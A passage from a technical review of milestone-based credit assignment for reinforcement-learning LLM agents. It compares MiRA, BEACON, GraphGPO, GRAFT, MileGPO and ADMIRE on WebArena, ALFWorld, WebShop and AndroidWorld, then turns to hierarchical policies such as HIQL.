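Here $G_t$ is the discounted sum of the shaped rewards from step $t$ to the end of the attempt, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. The part weighted by $\lambda$ looks one step ahead, and it has little noise but is affected by any errors in the value critic. The part weighted by $1-\lambda$ uses the rewards actually received over the rest of the attempt. It depends less on the critic, but it attributes everything that came after an action to that action.

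The filming task shows what the milestones add. Suppose that the agent opens the article on the television series, which raises $V$ from 0.35 to 0.60 and $P$ from 0.10 to 0.25. Over the next five steps $P$ rises steadily to 0.75, but then the agent makes a mistake with the map and fails. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a discount of 0.9, the target for opening the right article is as follows:

| Part of the target | Outcome reward only | With milestone rewards |
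|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Rest of the attempt | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Mixture | −0.08 | +0.02 |

Without milestones, the failure at the end makes a good early action look slightly bad, whereas milestones give that action a small positive target. These numbers are illustrative, but milestones are meant to improve credit assignment in this way.

The value critic also reduces the effect of errors in the potential critic. Suppose the agent opens the article on the film, which lowers $V$ to 0.10, and makes no further progress. The target is about −0.31 if $P$ stays at 0.10. If the potential critic wrongly treats the page as the right one and raises $P$ to 0.25, the target is −0.26, which still discourages the action.

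Wang and colleagues tested the mixture by removing the part based on the rest of the attempt. The success rate fell from about 31% at the start of training to about 25% in the early phases, then recovered to about 37% by the sixth phase. Their explanation for the early drop is that the value critic is poorly calibrated at first and one-step targets pass its errors directly to the policy.

The discount may matter more than it seems. Wang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.9$ for all their reinforcement-learning methods, but the value critic predicts the undiscounted probability of success. From a state with $V = 0.6$ and eight actions still to go, even a successful attempt has a return of only $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, so the part of the target based on the rest of the attempt is negative.

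Milestone rewards arrive sooner than the final success reward, so discounting reduces them less. In the nine-step example, they add about 0.23 to the return at the first action, compared with 0.43 from the final success. If the training code follows the published formula, some of MiRA's gain may come from offsetting the effect of discounting on long attempts. A discount factor closer to 1 might then achieve part of the gain without milestones.

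### Fitting the policy by regression

The policy update is a regression problem. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} - A_t\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move away from the reference. The loss is zero when the policy has multiplied the reference probability of the action by $e^{A_t/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a target of +0.1 raises the probability of an action by about 22%, and a target of −0.3 cuts it by about 45%. Once the policy has moved that far, the loss stops pushing.

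This loss suits stored trajectories because the actions can come from any policy. Wang and colleagues compared it with an update that minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In practice, that update imitates the stored actions and gives larger weights to better ones. Because the weights are never negative, it cannot directly make a bad action less likely. DigiRL's weighted imitation has the same limitation. With the KL update, MiRA reached only about 33% by the sixth phase.

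### Six phases of practice and training

MiRA runs these steps in each of its six phases:

1. The current policy attempts up to 400 tasks.
2. WebRL's judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the milestones.
3. The successful attempts go into a store that carries over between phases, and the instructions of the failed tasks go onto a separate list.
4. The value critic and the policy train on all the new attempts, including the failures, together with a selection of old successes from the store. The potential critic trains only on successes.
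5. Gemini 2.5 Flash looks through a pool of 1,573 generated tasks for ones that resemble the failures, and these become the tasks for the next phase.

The pool contains few map tasks, so for those the system writes new instructions by altering the ones that the agent failed.

MiRA selects old successes by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable an attempt is under the current policy. It keeps attempts with perplexity between about 1.1 and 2, meaning the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 on average. WebRL filters its stored attempts in a similar way. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues reached 36.4% with this range, 29.1% with no filter, 27.9% with only the most predictable attempts, and 23.6% with only the least predictable ones.

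All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, as do the scores that Wang and colleagues used to choose $\alpha$. They say they chose $\alpha$ on a held-out set from WebArena-Lite, but WebArena-Lite has only 165 tasks. They may therefore have tuned the method on the main test tasks, which would make MiRA's score on those tasks somewhat too high.

MiRA updates the agent offline, but the agent practises again before each update, on tasks selected based on its failures. Wang and colleagues chose this design because an agent that trains on a fixed set of tasks stops improving once it has learned what it can from them.

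Bai and colleagues give more direct evidence that fresh interaction matters. With about the same amount of data, DigiRL's success rate on one set of phone tasks was 62.8% when it trained only offline and 71.9% when it also practiced online afterward. On another set, the rates were 45.8% and 67.2%.

In MiRA, however, fresh attempts correct only some mistakes. If the value critic overrates a page, the agent will fail from there in the next phase and the critic will learn from the failure. The potential critic trains only on successes, so it doesn't get this correction.

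Wang and colleagues stopped training after six phases because the tasks had become repetitive. In samples of 200 tasks per phase, the share that was new relative to earlier phases fell from 74% in the first phase to 8% in the sixth. They don't claim that training had converged, and WebRL's original result came from eight phases and more interaction. A comparison at six phases could therefore favour a method that learns faster, even if both methods would eventually perform similarly.

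### Results against matched baselines

WebRL and MiRA start from the same model in the most informative comparisons. In the Gemma comparison, Wang and colleagues also used the same number of phases and the same test setup for both.

| Model and test set | After SFT | WebRL | MiRA | MiRA's lead over WebRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | 30.9% | 35.1% | 43.0% | 7.9 points |
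| Gemma 3 12B, WebArena (812 tasks) | 18.8% | 24.0% | 30.4% | 6.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | 20.6% | 38.8% | 41.2% | 2.4 points |

DigiRL scored 33.3% on WebArena-Lite with Gemma and 30.3% with Llama.

The 7.9-point lead on WebArena-Lite amounts to 13 tasks. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so this result alone is weak evidence. The 6.4-point lead on the full benchmark is more convincing because its margin of error is about 4.3 points.

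The full WebArena benchmark also includes 647 tasks outside WebArena-Lite, which matters if the tuning did use the smaller set. Subtracting the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks leaves scores of roughly 27% for MiRA and 21% for WebRL on the other 647. These scores are approximate because the two versions may not check every task in the same way. Wang and colleagues screened their training tasks for overlap with the 165 but not with the 647, so the scores on the 647 could be too high, though both methods used the same kind of training tasks.

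With Llama, the 2.4-point lead could easily be chance, since the standard errors between runs are 1.2 points for MiRA and 1.1 for WebRL. Wang and colleagues used the Llama agent that Qi and colleagues had released. It scored 38.8% in their test setup and 42.4% in the original one, and three repeated tests gave 37.6%, 38.8% and 40.0%.

MiRA's lead over WebRL is small on Llama but large on Gemma, and part of the Gemma lead may come from a weak baseline. WebRL added 18 points to the Llama model, which started at 20.6%, but only 4 to the Gemma model, which started at 30.9% and ended below the smaller Llama model. A model that starts out stronger may be harder to improve. But WebRL's developers trained the Llama version, while Wang and colleagues trained the Gemma version themselves and may not have got the best results from it.

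MiRA also received data that WebRL did not. Before the six phases began, the potential critic had learned from attempts at 1,237 tasks, some made by WebRL's Llama agent. The matched budget covers the six phases, and Wang and colleagues do not say that it includes this earlier stage.

The gain varied by site. MiRA completed 19 of the 35 shop-administration tasks, compared with 14 for WebRL. It also completed more of the 30 GitLab tasks (17 to 13) and the 45 shopping tasks (13 to 9). On Reddit, MiRA completed 14 of 19 tasks and WebRL completed 13. Each completed eight map tasks.

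The scores by site omit ten tasks, and the totals imply that MiRA completed none of them. They may be tasks that span several sites, such as the filming task, which uses Wikipedia and a map. If so, milestones did not help where one might expect them to help most.

### From 6.4% to 43.0%

The abstract describes MiRA as taking Gemma 3 12B from 6.4% to 43.0%. The 6.4% is the score of the model before any training on web tasks, so the full gain of 36.6 points combines several changes:

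| Stage | Score on WebArena-Lite | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B before training | 6.4% | |
| After SFT | 30.9% | 24.5 points |
| After reinforcement learning without milestones (WebRL) | 35.1% | 4.2 points |
| After reinforcement learning with milestones (MiRA) | 43.0% | 7.9 points |

SFT accounts for two thirds of the gain. MiRA's additions to WebRL account for at most 7.9 points, a little over a fifth of the gain. MiRA replaces WebRL's reinforcement learning rather than running after it, so the last two rows compare separate training runs from the same SFT model. Qi and colleagues report WebRL's result in a similar way, and SFT alone had raised their Llama model from 4.8% to 20.6%.

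The two versions of MiRA's paper also describe SFT differently. In March, Wang and colleagues wrote that they had fine-tuned the model on the WebArena-Lite dataset, which might mean the test tasks. The November version describes a separate set of starter tasks that doesn't overlap with the test tasks. Any overlap would inflate every score after SFT, but it would affect WebRL and MiRA alike, because both start from the same fine-tuned model.

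### What changed in the agent's behaviour

After MiRA, the Gemma agent got stuck in about 21% of its attempts, down from 33% after SFT. Wang and colleagues also found that most attempts stalled at the first two milestones before reinforcement learning. By the sixth phase, the agent usually worked through its milestones in order.

The most common failure is now a wrong answer, which occurs in about 31% of attempts. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Training rewards the agent for ending a task successfully, which makes it too ready to stop. WebRL's judge also tends to accept an attempt that reached the right page without checking the details of the answer, so some wrong answers earn the full reward during training. Milestones help little, because a milestone such as "find the grand total" can look complete when the agent has opened the right invoice but misread the number.

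MiRA's gain does not come from more computation at test time. The agent used a median of 82,000 input tokens per attempt, compared with 86,000 for WebRL, and took 11 actions instead of 12. The additional computation is in training. A full run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, or 580 GPU-hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro also checks every step of every attempt. With 400 tasks per phase, one attempt per task and 11 steps per attempt, that is about 26,000 checks. Wang and colleagues do not report the cost of these checks.

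### Limits

Wang and colleagues describe a cold-start problem. If the agent cannot reach the first milestone, it earns almost no milestone reward, and training again depends on a single sparse reward. MiRA therefore works better on tasks that the agent can already begin. The potential critic may make the problem worse, because it learns only from successful attempts. A type of task that no agent has completed adds nothing to its training data, even if agents often reach the first two milestones. The critic can then estimate progress on such tasks only by generalizing from others.

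MiRA also depends on a strong teacher. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the milestones and checks them, so its mistakes affect the reward. Wang and colleagues did not train agents with milestones from any other model, so it is unclear how much worse MiRA would do with a weaker teacher.

The tests cover two small models on one family of simulated websites, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the method would transfer to other websites. WebArena-Lite is a subset of WebArena, so results on one do not independently confirm results on the other.

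The MiRA team has not released its code or trained models, citing an internal review. Another team could rebuild MiRA from the published algorithms, prompts and most of the settings, but would have to choose its own values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which neither version of the paper gives.

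## Milestones in on-policy reinforcement learning

MiRA needs a strong model to check every step of every attempt and two critics to turn those checks into credit. BEACON, which extends GRPO, uses neither and detects milestones with simple rules. Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Baidu, a different team from MiRA's, presented it at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

### What GRPO wastes

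Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on ALFWorld with plain GRPO and sorted its attempts by outcome. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone, such as picking up the right object, but failed the task. Fewer than 27% succeeded. The partial successes received a reward of 0, the same as attempts that reached no milestone.

Wang and colleagues' claim that partial successes give no learning signal is true only when the whole group fails. In other groups the effect is worse, because GRPO penalises every action in a partial success, including the ones that reached the milestone.

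The agent also succeeded less often in training than in tests, probably because it chose its actions more randomly in training (a sampling temperature of 1.0, versus 0.4 in tests). By round 120, the GRPO agent's test success rate on the training curve was 60%, but fewer than 27% of its sampled training attempts were succeeding.

Wang and colleagues also studied actions that several attempts took in the same state. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts succeeded, with credits of +1.73 for success and −0.58 for failure. If one successful attempt and three failed ones opened the same drawer, the credits for opening it add up to zero. If both successful attempts and two failed ones opened it, half of the total credit remains after the positive and negative credits cancel.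 Across all repeated actions, the remaining share fell below 20%.

Some of this cancellation is correct. In the first case, a quarter of the attempts that opened the drawer succeeded, the same rate as the whole group, so opening it should get neither positive nor negative credit. In general, the contradictory credit is noise that would average out over enough attempts. Milestones are useful here if they let the agent learn from fewer attempts.

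Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*. Early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress toward the goal, and about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

### How BEACON assigns credit

BEACON needs a rule that returns 1 for each step that completes a subgoal and 0 otherwise. On ALFWorld, the rule searches the environment's text replies for events such as successfully picking up or heating an object. On WebShop, it checks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. ScienceWorld reports completed subgoals itself, so the rule uses those reports. The method requires no model to judge the steps, but someone has to write a rule for each environment.

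BEACON then cuts each attempt at its milestones. An attempt that reached two milestones has three segments, and the last one is unfinished unless the attempt ended on a milestone. If step $t$ lies in a segment that ended with a milestone at step $t_k$, its reward is

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t}$$

where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the milestone reward and $\gamma = 0.95$. Steps in an unfinished segment get 0. The list of settings in the paper gives no value for $R_{\text{ms}}$, so the examples below set it to 1.

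Suppose the agent has to heat an egg, and in one attempt it reaches the milestone of picking up the egg at the fourth step. The rewards for the four steps are $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$, $0.95^2 \approx 0.903$, 0.95 and 1, an average of 0.927. The reward depends only on how close the step is to the milestone, so a pointless detour two steps before the pick-up gets the same reward as a useful move would have.

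BEACON next compares these rewards with those of the other attempts that reached the same milestone. If $G_k$ is the set of attempts that reached milestone $k$, the segment-level advantage of a step is

$$A^{\text{seg}}_{t} = r_t - \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{j \in G_k} \bar r^{(j)}_k$$

where $\bar r^{(j)}_k$ is the average reward per step in attempt $j$'s segment $k$. Say that one other attempt also found the egg but needed eight steps, with an average reward of 0.841. The baseline is then 0.884, and the credits for the quick attempt are:

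| Step | Reward | Segment-level advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 | −0.027 |
| 2 | 0.903 | +0.018 |
| 3 | 0.950 | +0.066 |
| 4 (picks up the egg) | 1.000 | +0.116 |

The slow attempt gets −0.186 for its first step and a small negative credit on average. BEACON then adds the segment-level advantage, with equal weight, to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. A later mistake therefore still lowers the credit for finding the egg, but it doesn't change the segment-level part.

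Reaching a milestone earns no net credit under this formula, because the segment-level advantage always averages zero over the attempts that reached it. For example, if only one attempt found the egg, BEACON compares it with itself, and its four steps get −0.070, −0.025, +0.023 and +0.073. The formula gives more credit to quick attempts than to slow ones, and to late steps than to early ones.

The published algorithm computes segment-level advantages only for attempts that reached the milestone, so the steps the other six spent searching without success get none. An attempt that never finds the egg would therefore come out slightly better than one that finds it slowly. If the code also applies the formula to those steps, with their reward of 0, each gets about −0.88, and training strongly favors finding the egg. The second version seems much more likely to work, but the paper does not describe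 it.

BEACON left far fewer actions without any signal than GRPO did. Under GRPO, nearly all samples had an advantage close to zero at the start of training, and about 55% still did after 150 rounds. Under BEACON, the share fell from 45% to about 10%.

Wang and colleagues also say that BEACON raised "effective sample utilization" from GRPO's 23.7% to 82.0%. GRPO's figure counts only full successes. If BEACON's figure also counts partial successes, the comparable figure for GRPO is about 63%, because another 39% of its attempts were partial successes. If BEACON's figure counts only full successes, the rise mostly means that the agent succeeded more often.

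### When earlier history still matters

Judging each segment separately makes sense only if what happens after a milestone depends on the state at the milestone and hardly at all on how the agent got there. Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption. If it holds, how well the agent did in one segment does not predict how well it will do in later ones, and later mistakes add no noise to the credit for each segment.

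The assumption is reasonable for the egg, because once the agent is holding it, the route it took through the kitchen hardly matters. It fails for an agent that has to buy a tent and a sleeping bag for no more than $200 in total. If the agent puts the first tent it sees in the basket, for $180, it reaches the milestone quickly and gets good segment-level credit, but it can no longer complete the task.

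Wang and colleagues mention carrying limits and time limits as cases of this kind. The 30-step cap in their ALFWorld tests is a time limit, so an agent that spends 25 steps finding the first of two objects has five left for the second. The decay helps here because it favours quick segments, and the GRPO part of the advantage still reflects the final result.

### BEACON's results

The main comparison is with GiGPO, which also assigns credit to individual steps but uses no milestones. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. GiGPO finds states that recur across the eight attempts and compares the actions the agent took there by the discounted final reward of each attempt. It adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

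The table shows success rates in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5, as Wang and colleagues report them.

| Tasks | GRPO, 1.5B | GiGPO, 1.5B | BEACON, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | GiGPO, 7B | BEACON, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, short | 76.7 | 90.7 | 96.8 | 84.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| ALFWorld, medium | 73.9 | 84.3 | 87.0 | 79.7 | 91.8 | 94.9 |
| ALFWorld, long | 53.5 | 79.5 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 79.2 | 90.0 |
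| ALFWorld, all | 72.8 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 79.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1 | 25.8 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 64.3 |

On ALFWorld, BEACON's lead over GiGPO is largest on the long tasks, at 13.4 points for the small model and 10.8 for the larger one. Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that states recur less often as policies improve and attempts diverge, so GiGPO has less to compare. But Feng and colleagues measured recurrence during training on ALFWorld and found that more than 65% of states recurred. By round 140, most groups contained six to eight steps because all eight attempts were doing much the same thing. A shortage of repeated states is therefore unlikely to be GiGPO's problem here, although it also learns nothing from comparing identical actions.

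The long tasks are the two-object tasks, and fixed weighted averages of the scores on the other five task types reproduce every method's short and medium scores. The small BEACON agent did better on long tasks than on medium ones, which suggests that task type matters at least as much as length.

The biggest problem is that BEACON's baselines almost certainly come from a separate experiment, since the ALFWorld and WebShop scores for GRPO and GiGPO match those of Feng and colleagues to the last digit. Feng and colleagues describe ALFWorld episodes of up to 50 steps, whereas the BEACON agents had 30, which if anything made BEACON's task harder. Feng and colleagues also tested a second version of GiGPO that is missing from BEACON's table. It scored 85.2% on long tasks with the larger model, which cuts BEACON's lead to 4.8 points.

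Wang and colleagues trained each model once and tested it on 128 samples. A score of 92.9% corresponds to 13 successes out of 14 or 26 out of 28, so one or two tasks could change it by several points. Feng and colleagues averaged results over three training seeds, and GiGPO's 79.5% on the two-object tasks has a spread of 7.7 points.

ScienceWorld provides better evidence. Feng and colleagues did not use it, so the BEACON team presumably trained these baselines itself. For the small model, the scores correspond to 27, 33 and 58 successes out of 128. BEACON's lead of 19.5 points over GiGPO is well above the margin of error of about 11 points, but it comes from a single training run.

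### The baselines have improved

Cheng and colleagues, including GiGPO's lead author, Lang Feng, retrained GRPO and GiGPO and obtained much better scores. They also introduced GraphGPO, which fixes a weakness in how GiGPO compares actions.

Suppose a WebShop agent is on a search results page. In one attempt it opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another it clicks through to the next page and fails. With a discount of 0.95, GiGPO assigns returns of 0.86 to opening the wrong item, 0.95 to opening the right one and 0 to moving to the next page. Opening the wrong item gets above-average credit because the attempt later succeeded.

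GraphGPO merges all eight attempts into one graph, with states as nodes and actions as links, and counts the steps from each state to success along any path in the graph. The agent is one step from success after opening the right item and three steps away after opening the wrong one. The next page has no known path to success, so GraphGPO treats it as one step further away than the most distant state that has one. Opening the wrong item now gets below-average credit.

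Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, build the same kind of graph but replace the shortest path with an average. Their method, GRAFT, estimates each state's value from the outcomes of everything that followed it in the eight attempts, discounted for distance, and gives each action credit for the change in value. The estimate plays the role of a critic, but it needs no extra model. Here are the success rates of the small model under each method:

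| Method | Trained by | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GRPO | Cheng and colleagues | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| GiGPO | Feng and colleagues | 86.1–86.7% | 65.0–67.4% |
| GiGPO | Cheng and colleagues | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| BEACON | Wang and colleagues | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| GraphGPO | Cheng and colleagues | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| GRAFT | Yao and colleagues | 97.4% | 82.3% |

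Against the retrained GiGPO, BEACON's lead shrinks to half a point on ALFWorld and two points on WebShop. Cheng and colleagues list 93.7% for GiGPO on the two-object tasks. That score would also remove BEACON's lead on long tasks, though scores for single task types are noisy. The papers differ in step limits and possibly in training length, so small gaps in this table mean little. But GraphGPO and GRAFT, which use only final outcomes, do at least as well on these two benchmarks as BEACON does with milestones.

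### Milestones inferred from the attempts

In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of different actions that an agent took in the same state. They report that GraphGPO gave both actions equal credit in 54.4% of pairs on ALFWorld and 72.7% on WebShop, because both led to states equally far from success. But one of these states may lead to success far more reliably than the other. MileGPO therefore searches the graph for the reliable states and treats them as milestones.

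Any state that a successful attempt passed through is a candidate, apart from the final one. Its score is the sum of three parts:

- How much more often attempts that visited it succeeded, compared with the whole group.
- The share of successful attempts that visited it.
- A smaller part for how well connected it is in the graph.

Suppose three of eight attempts succeed, and all three pass through a state that only one failed attempt visits. Of the attempts that visit this state, 75% succeed, compared with 37.5% of all eight, so the first part is 0.375. The second part is 1, for a total of 1.375 before accounting for connectivity.

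By this measure the starting state also scores 1, since every successful attempt begins there. MileGPO therefore also checks whether some step into each candidate state brought the agent closer to success and did better than the alternatives the agent tried from the same state. On ALFWorld, MileGPO drops candidates that show no progress of this kind. The starting state fails the check because no step leads to it, unless an attempt returns there.

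MileGPO also identifies traps, which are states that only failed attempts visited and that either appear in several failures or were revisited within one. The agent gets extra credit for moving toward a milestone and loses some for moving toward a trap. This bonus matters most far from the goal, because GraphGPO's credit shrinks quickly with distance. With the published settings, GraphGPO's reward for reaching a state three steps from success is 0.08, while the bonus for reaching a top-scoring milestone there can be about 2. MileGPO limits the bonus's influence by normalising it separately and, on ALFWorld, giving it a weight of only 0.2.

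Qian and colleagues trained GiGPO, GraphGPO and MileGPO themselves with the same small model and settings. They extended training to 300 rounds because the earlier baselines had not converged. On ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar households, GiGPO scored 90.2%, GraphGPO 91.5% and MileGPO 94.6%. On WebShop, they scored 76.2%, 74.8% and 78.6%, respectively.

This comparison is much fairer than BEACON's, but the 3.1-point lead over GraphGPO is about four tasks out of 134. The reported spread of 0.3 points comes from testing one trained model three times, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. On WebShop, MileGPO's score is the same as the one Cheng and colleagues reported for GraphGPO.

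Qian and colleagues also replayed stored WebShop attempts to see what the milestones add. They found 569 pairs in which GraphGPO gave equal credit to an action from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt. Milestone credit weighted by score, without the second check, ranked the successful action higher in 26.5% of the pairs, but most pairs remained tied.

### Milestones for phone agents

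Phone screens rarely repeat exactly, and nobody has written rules for the subgoals of every app. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes ADMIRE, in which a language model, GPT-4o, writes the milestones. When the agent first completes a task, GPT-4o reduces the successful attempt to a short list of necessary steps, such as opening a menu or entering a name. If the agent later finds a better route, GPT-4o revises the list. In MiRA, by contrast, the teacher writes the milestones before the agent has tried anything.

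To check whether the agent has reached a milestone, ADMIRE compares a short description of the agent's action with the next milestone. Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns sentences into vectors, measures how similar they are, and a score above 0.75 counts as a match. The agent has to complete the milestones in order. On 500 pairs labelled by hand, this method was 81.3% accurate and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o was 85.4% accurate and took 780 seconds.

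The check uses the description of an action, not its effect. An agent that means to tap "Add" but hits "Delete" could still earn the milestone if the description mentions "Add". BEACON's rules check for a change in the environment, so they are less prone to this error.

When an attempt succeeds, ADMIRE gives a bonus only to the steps that matched a milestone. When an attempt fails, every step gets a reward proportional to the share of milestones the attempt completed, and matching steps get a further bonus. Suppose a failed attempt completes three of four milestones, and each match has a similarity of 0.9. At the initial milestone weight of 0.3, matching steps get 0.36 and other steps get 0.225. In a successful attempt, matching steps get 1.27 and other steps get 1, so the rewards for success are still much larger. The milestone weight shrinks by 1% per epoch.

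Most of the credit in a failed attempt is therefore the same for all its steps. The agent can learn which failures came closest, even when the whole group fails, but it learns little about which steps were responsible. ADMIRE does more to reduce the waste of partial successes than to resolve contradictory credit.

Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads screenshots, on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. They compared ADMIRE with a reward for the outcome only and with a process reward, for which GPT-4o judged every step:

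| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Process reward | ADMIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 18.1% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 32.8% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 44.0% |

ADMIRE's headline gain of more than 10 points is relative to the model before this training. Compared with the outcome reward, the gain is 4.3 points for each model, or five tasks out of 116. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points for the larger model. On the 21 hard tasks, the larger model solved three before training (14.3%), two with the outcome reward (9.5%) and four with ADMIRE (19.0%). These results all favor ADMIRE, but they are too noisy to show that it is particularly good at long tasks.

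Zheng and colleagues also tested ADMIRE with the small text model on ALFWorld. ADMIRE scored 78.1% with GRPO, compared with 75.8% for the outcome reward. It scored 87.5% with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, compared with 78.9% for the outcome reward, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered as much as the milestones.

Milestone lists that people wrote in advance worked nearly as well as the ones GPT-4o wrote for ADMIRE. With the larger model, the human-written lists gave 41.4% on AndroidWorld and 63.0% on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 small interface tasks that the agent had not trained on, compared with 44.0% and 61.1% for ADMIRE's lists. The main advantage of using GPT-4o may be that people don't have to write the lists. Compared with the outcome reward, ADMIRE made training about 13% longer, while the process reward more than doubled the time.

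### What each method needs to know

| | BEACON | MileGPO | ADMIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where milestones come from | Rules written for each environment | States that lead reliably to success in the current eight attempts | GPT-4o's summary of the agent's own successes |
| What the method requires | Subgoals that leave a visible trace | States that repeat exactly across attempts | Text descriptions of the agent's actions |
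| Extra models in training | None | None | GPT-4o and Sentence-BERT |
| Before any success on a task | Milestones already available | No milestones, only traps | No milestones |

The last row matters most for hard tasks. At a success rate of 2%, most groups contain no success, so MileGPO has no successful attempt from which to infer milestones, though it can still penalise states that the agent keeps revisiting. ADMIRE keeps its milestone lists from one epoch to the next, so a single success gives it a list for the rest of training. It had lists for 83.8% of the training tasks after 100 epochs and 92.7% by the end. The agent never completed the remaining 7% or so, and therefore never had milestones for them. BEACON can reward progress on such tasks from the start if someone has written the rules.

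MileGPO requires states to repeat exactly, which is easy in ALFWorld and WebShop because the same action produces the same text. It would be much harder on live websites, where advertisements and timestamps change between visits. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit for GiGPO and suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones, which GRAFT can optionally do. Merging states also depends on an assumption like BEACON's, which can fail when two attempts reach the same page with different items in the basket.

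The methods also differ in whether their milestones add information beyond the agent's own attempts. MileGPO derives its milestones entirely from the outcomes and states of those attempts, so any gain comes from using the same data better. BEACON and ADMIRE use knowledge from a programmer or a stronger model, which GRPO and GiGPO do not have. This knowledge seems to add little on ALFWorld, since MileGPO reached 94.6% without it. It should help most where successes are rare, and BEACON's large lead on ScienceWorld is consistent with this, though Qian and colleagues did not test MileGPO there.

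## Subgoals as a separate level of decision

BEACON, MileGPO and ADMIRE change how much credit each action gets, but the agent still decides only what to do next. In a hierarchical policy, a high-level policy chooses subgoals and a low-level policy acts toward them. The high-level policy chooses again after a fixed number of steps or once the agent reaches the subgoal. In the filming task, its choices might include "open the article on the television series" and "find the college on the map".

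The two policies usually learn from different rewards. The high-level policy receives the task reward earned while its subgoal is active, and the low-level policy receives a reward for reaching the subgoal. Each therefore faces a shorter problem than a single flat policy would. The most precise arguments for why this should help concern learning from stored trajectories, and the evidence for them comes from simulated robots and mazes, not language models.

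### How errors build up over a long task

MiRA's value critic learns directly from whether each attempt succeeded. Many offline methods instead use temporal-difference learning, in which the critic's target for one state includes its own prediction for the next:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

This lets the critic combine parts of different attempts. Suppose one attempt finds the name of the college and then fails, while another gets from that same page to the right place on the map. The critic can learn from the second attempt that the first was going well until its mistake.

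The drawback is that every target also includes the error in the next prediction. Suppose that each update adds an error of 0.02 in the same direction. Thirty steps from the end, the critic is off by 0.6, which is useless for a probability of success. If the high-level policy chooses a subgoal every $c$ steps, its critic can jump from one choice to the next:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{c-1} r_{t+c-1} + \gamma^c V(s_{t+c})$$

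A task of $T$ steps then needs a chain of only about $T/c$ updates. With $c = 6$, a thirty-step task needs five updates, and the error is 0.1. The low-level policy also has a chain, but it is only six steps long.

If the errors were random and partly cancelled out, the totals would be about 0.11 and 0.04, and the longer chain would do much less harm. Offline learning probably falls in between, because the learner tends to prefer actions it overrates and cannot test them.

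### HIQL and the problem of distant goals

Even fairly small errors in a critic can make it unreliable for choosing actions when the goal is far away. A wrong step adds little to a long path because the agent can correct it on the next step, so the right and wrong actions have nearly the same value. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) argues that the critic's errors then hide the difference.

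They illustrate this with an agent on a line that can move one unit left or right and gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so the true value of a position is minus its distance from the goal. Suppose the goal is 100 steps to the right, and the critic's error at each position is random, independent of its errors elsewhere, and typically 10% of the distance to the goal. The table compares a flat policy with a hierarchy that uses subgoals 10 steps away.

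| Decision | Value of the right choice | Value of the wrong choice | Typical error in the difference | Chance of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy: next step, with the goal 100 steps away | −99 | −101 | 14.1 | 44% |
| High-level policy: subgoal 10 steps to the right or left | −90 | −110 | 14.2 | 8% |
| Low-level policy: next step, with the subgoal 10 steps away | −9 | −11 | 1.4 | 8% |

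The high-level policy compares positions that are further apart, so the difference in value is ten times larger. The low-level policy has a nearby target, so the error is ten times smaller. In general, a policy whose target is $d$ moves away chooses the wrong direction with probability

$$p(d) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{d^2+1}}\right)$$

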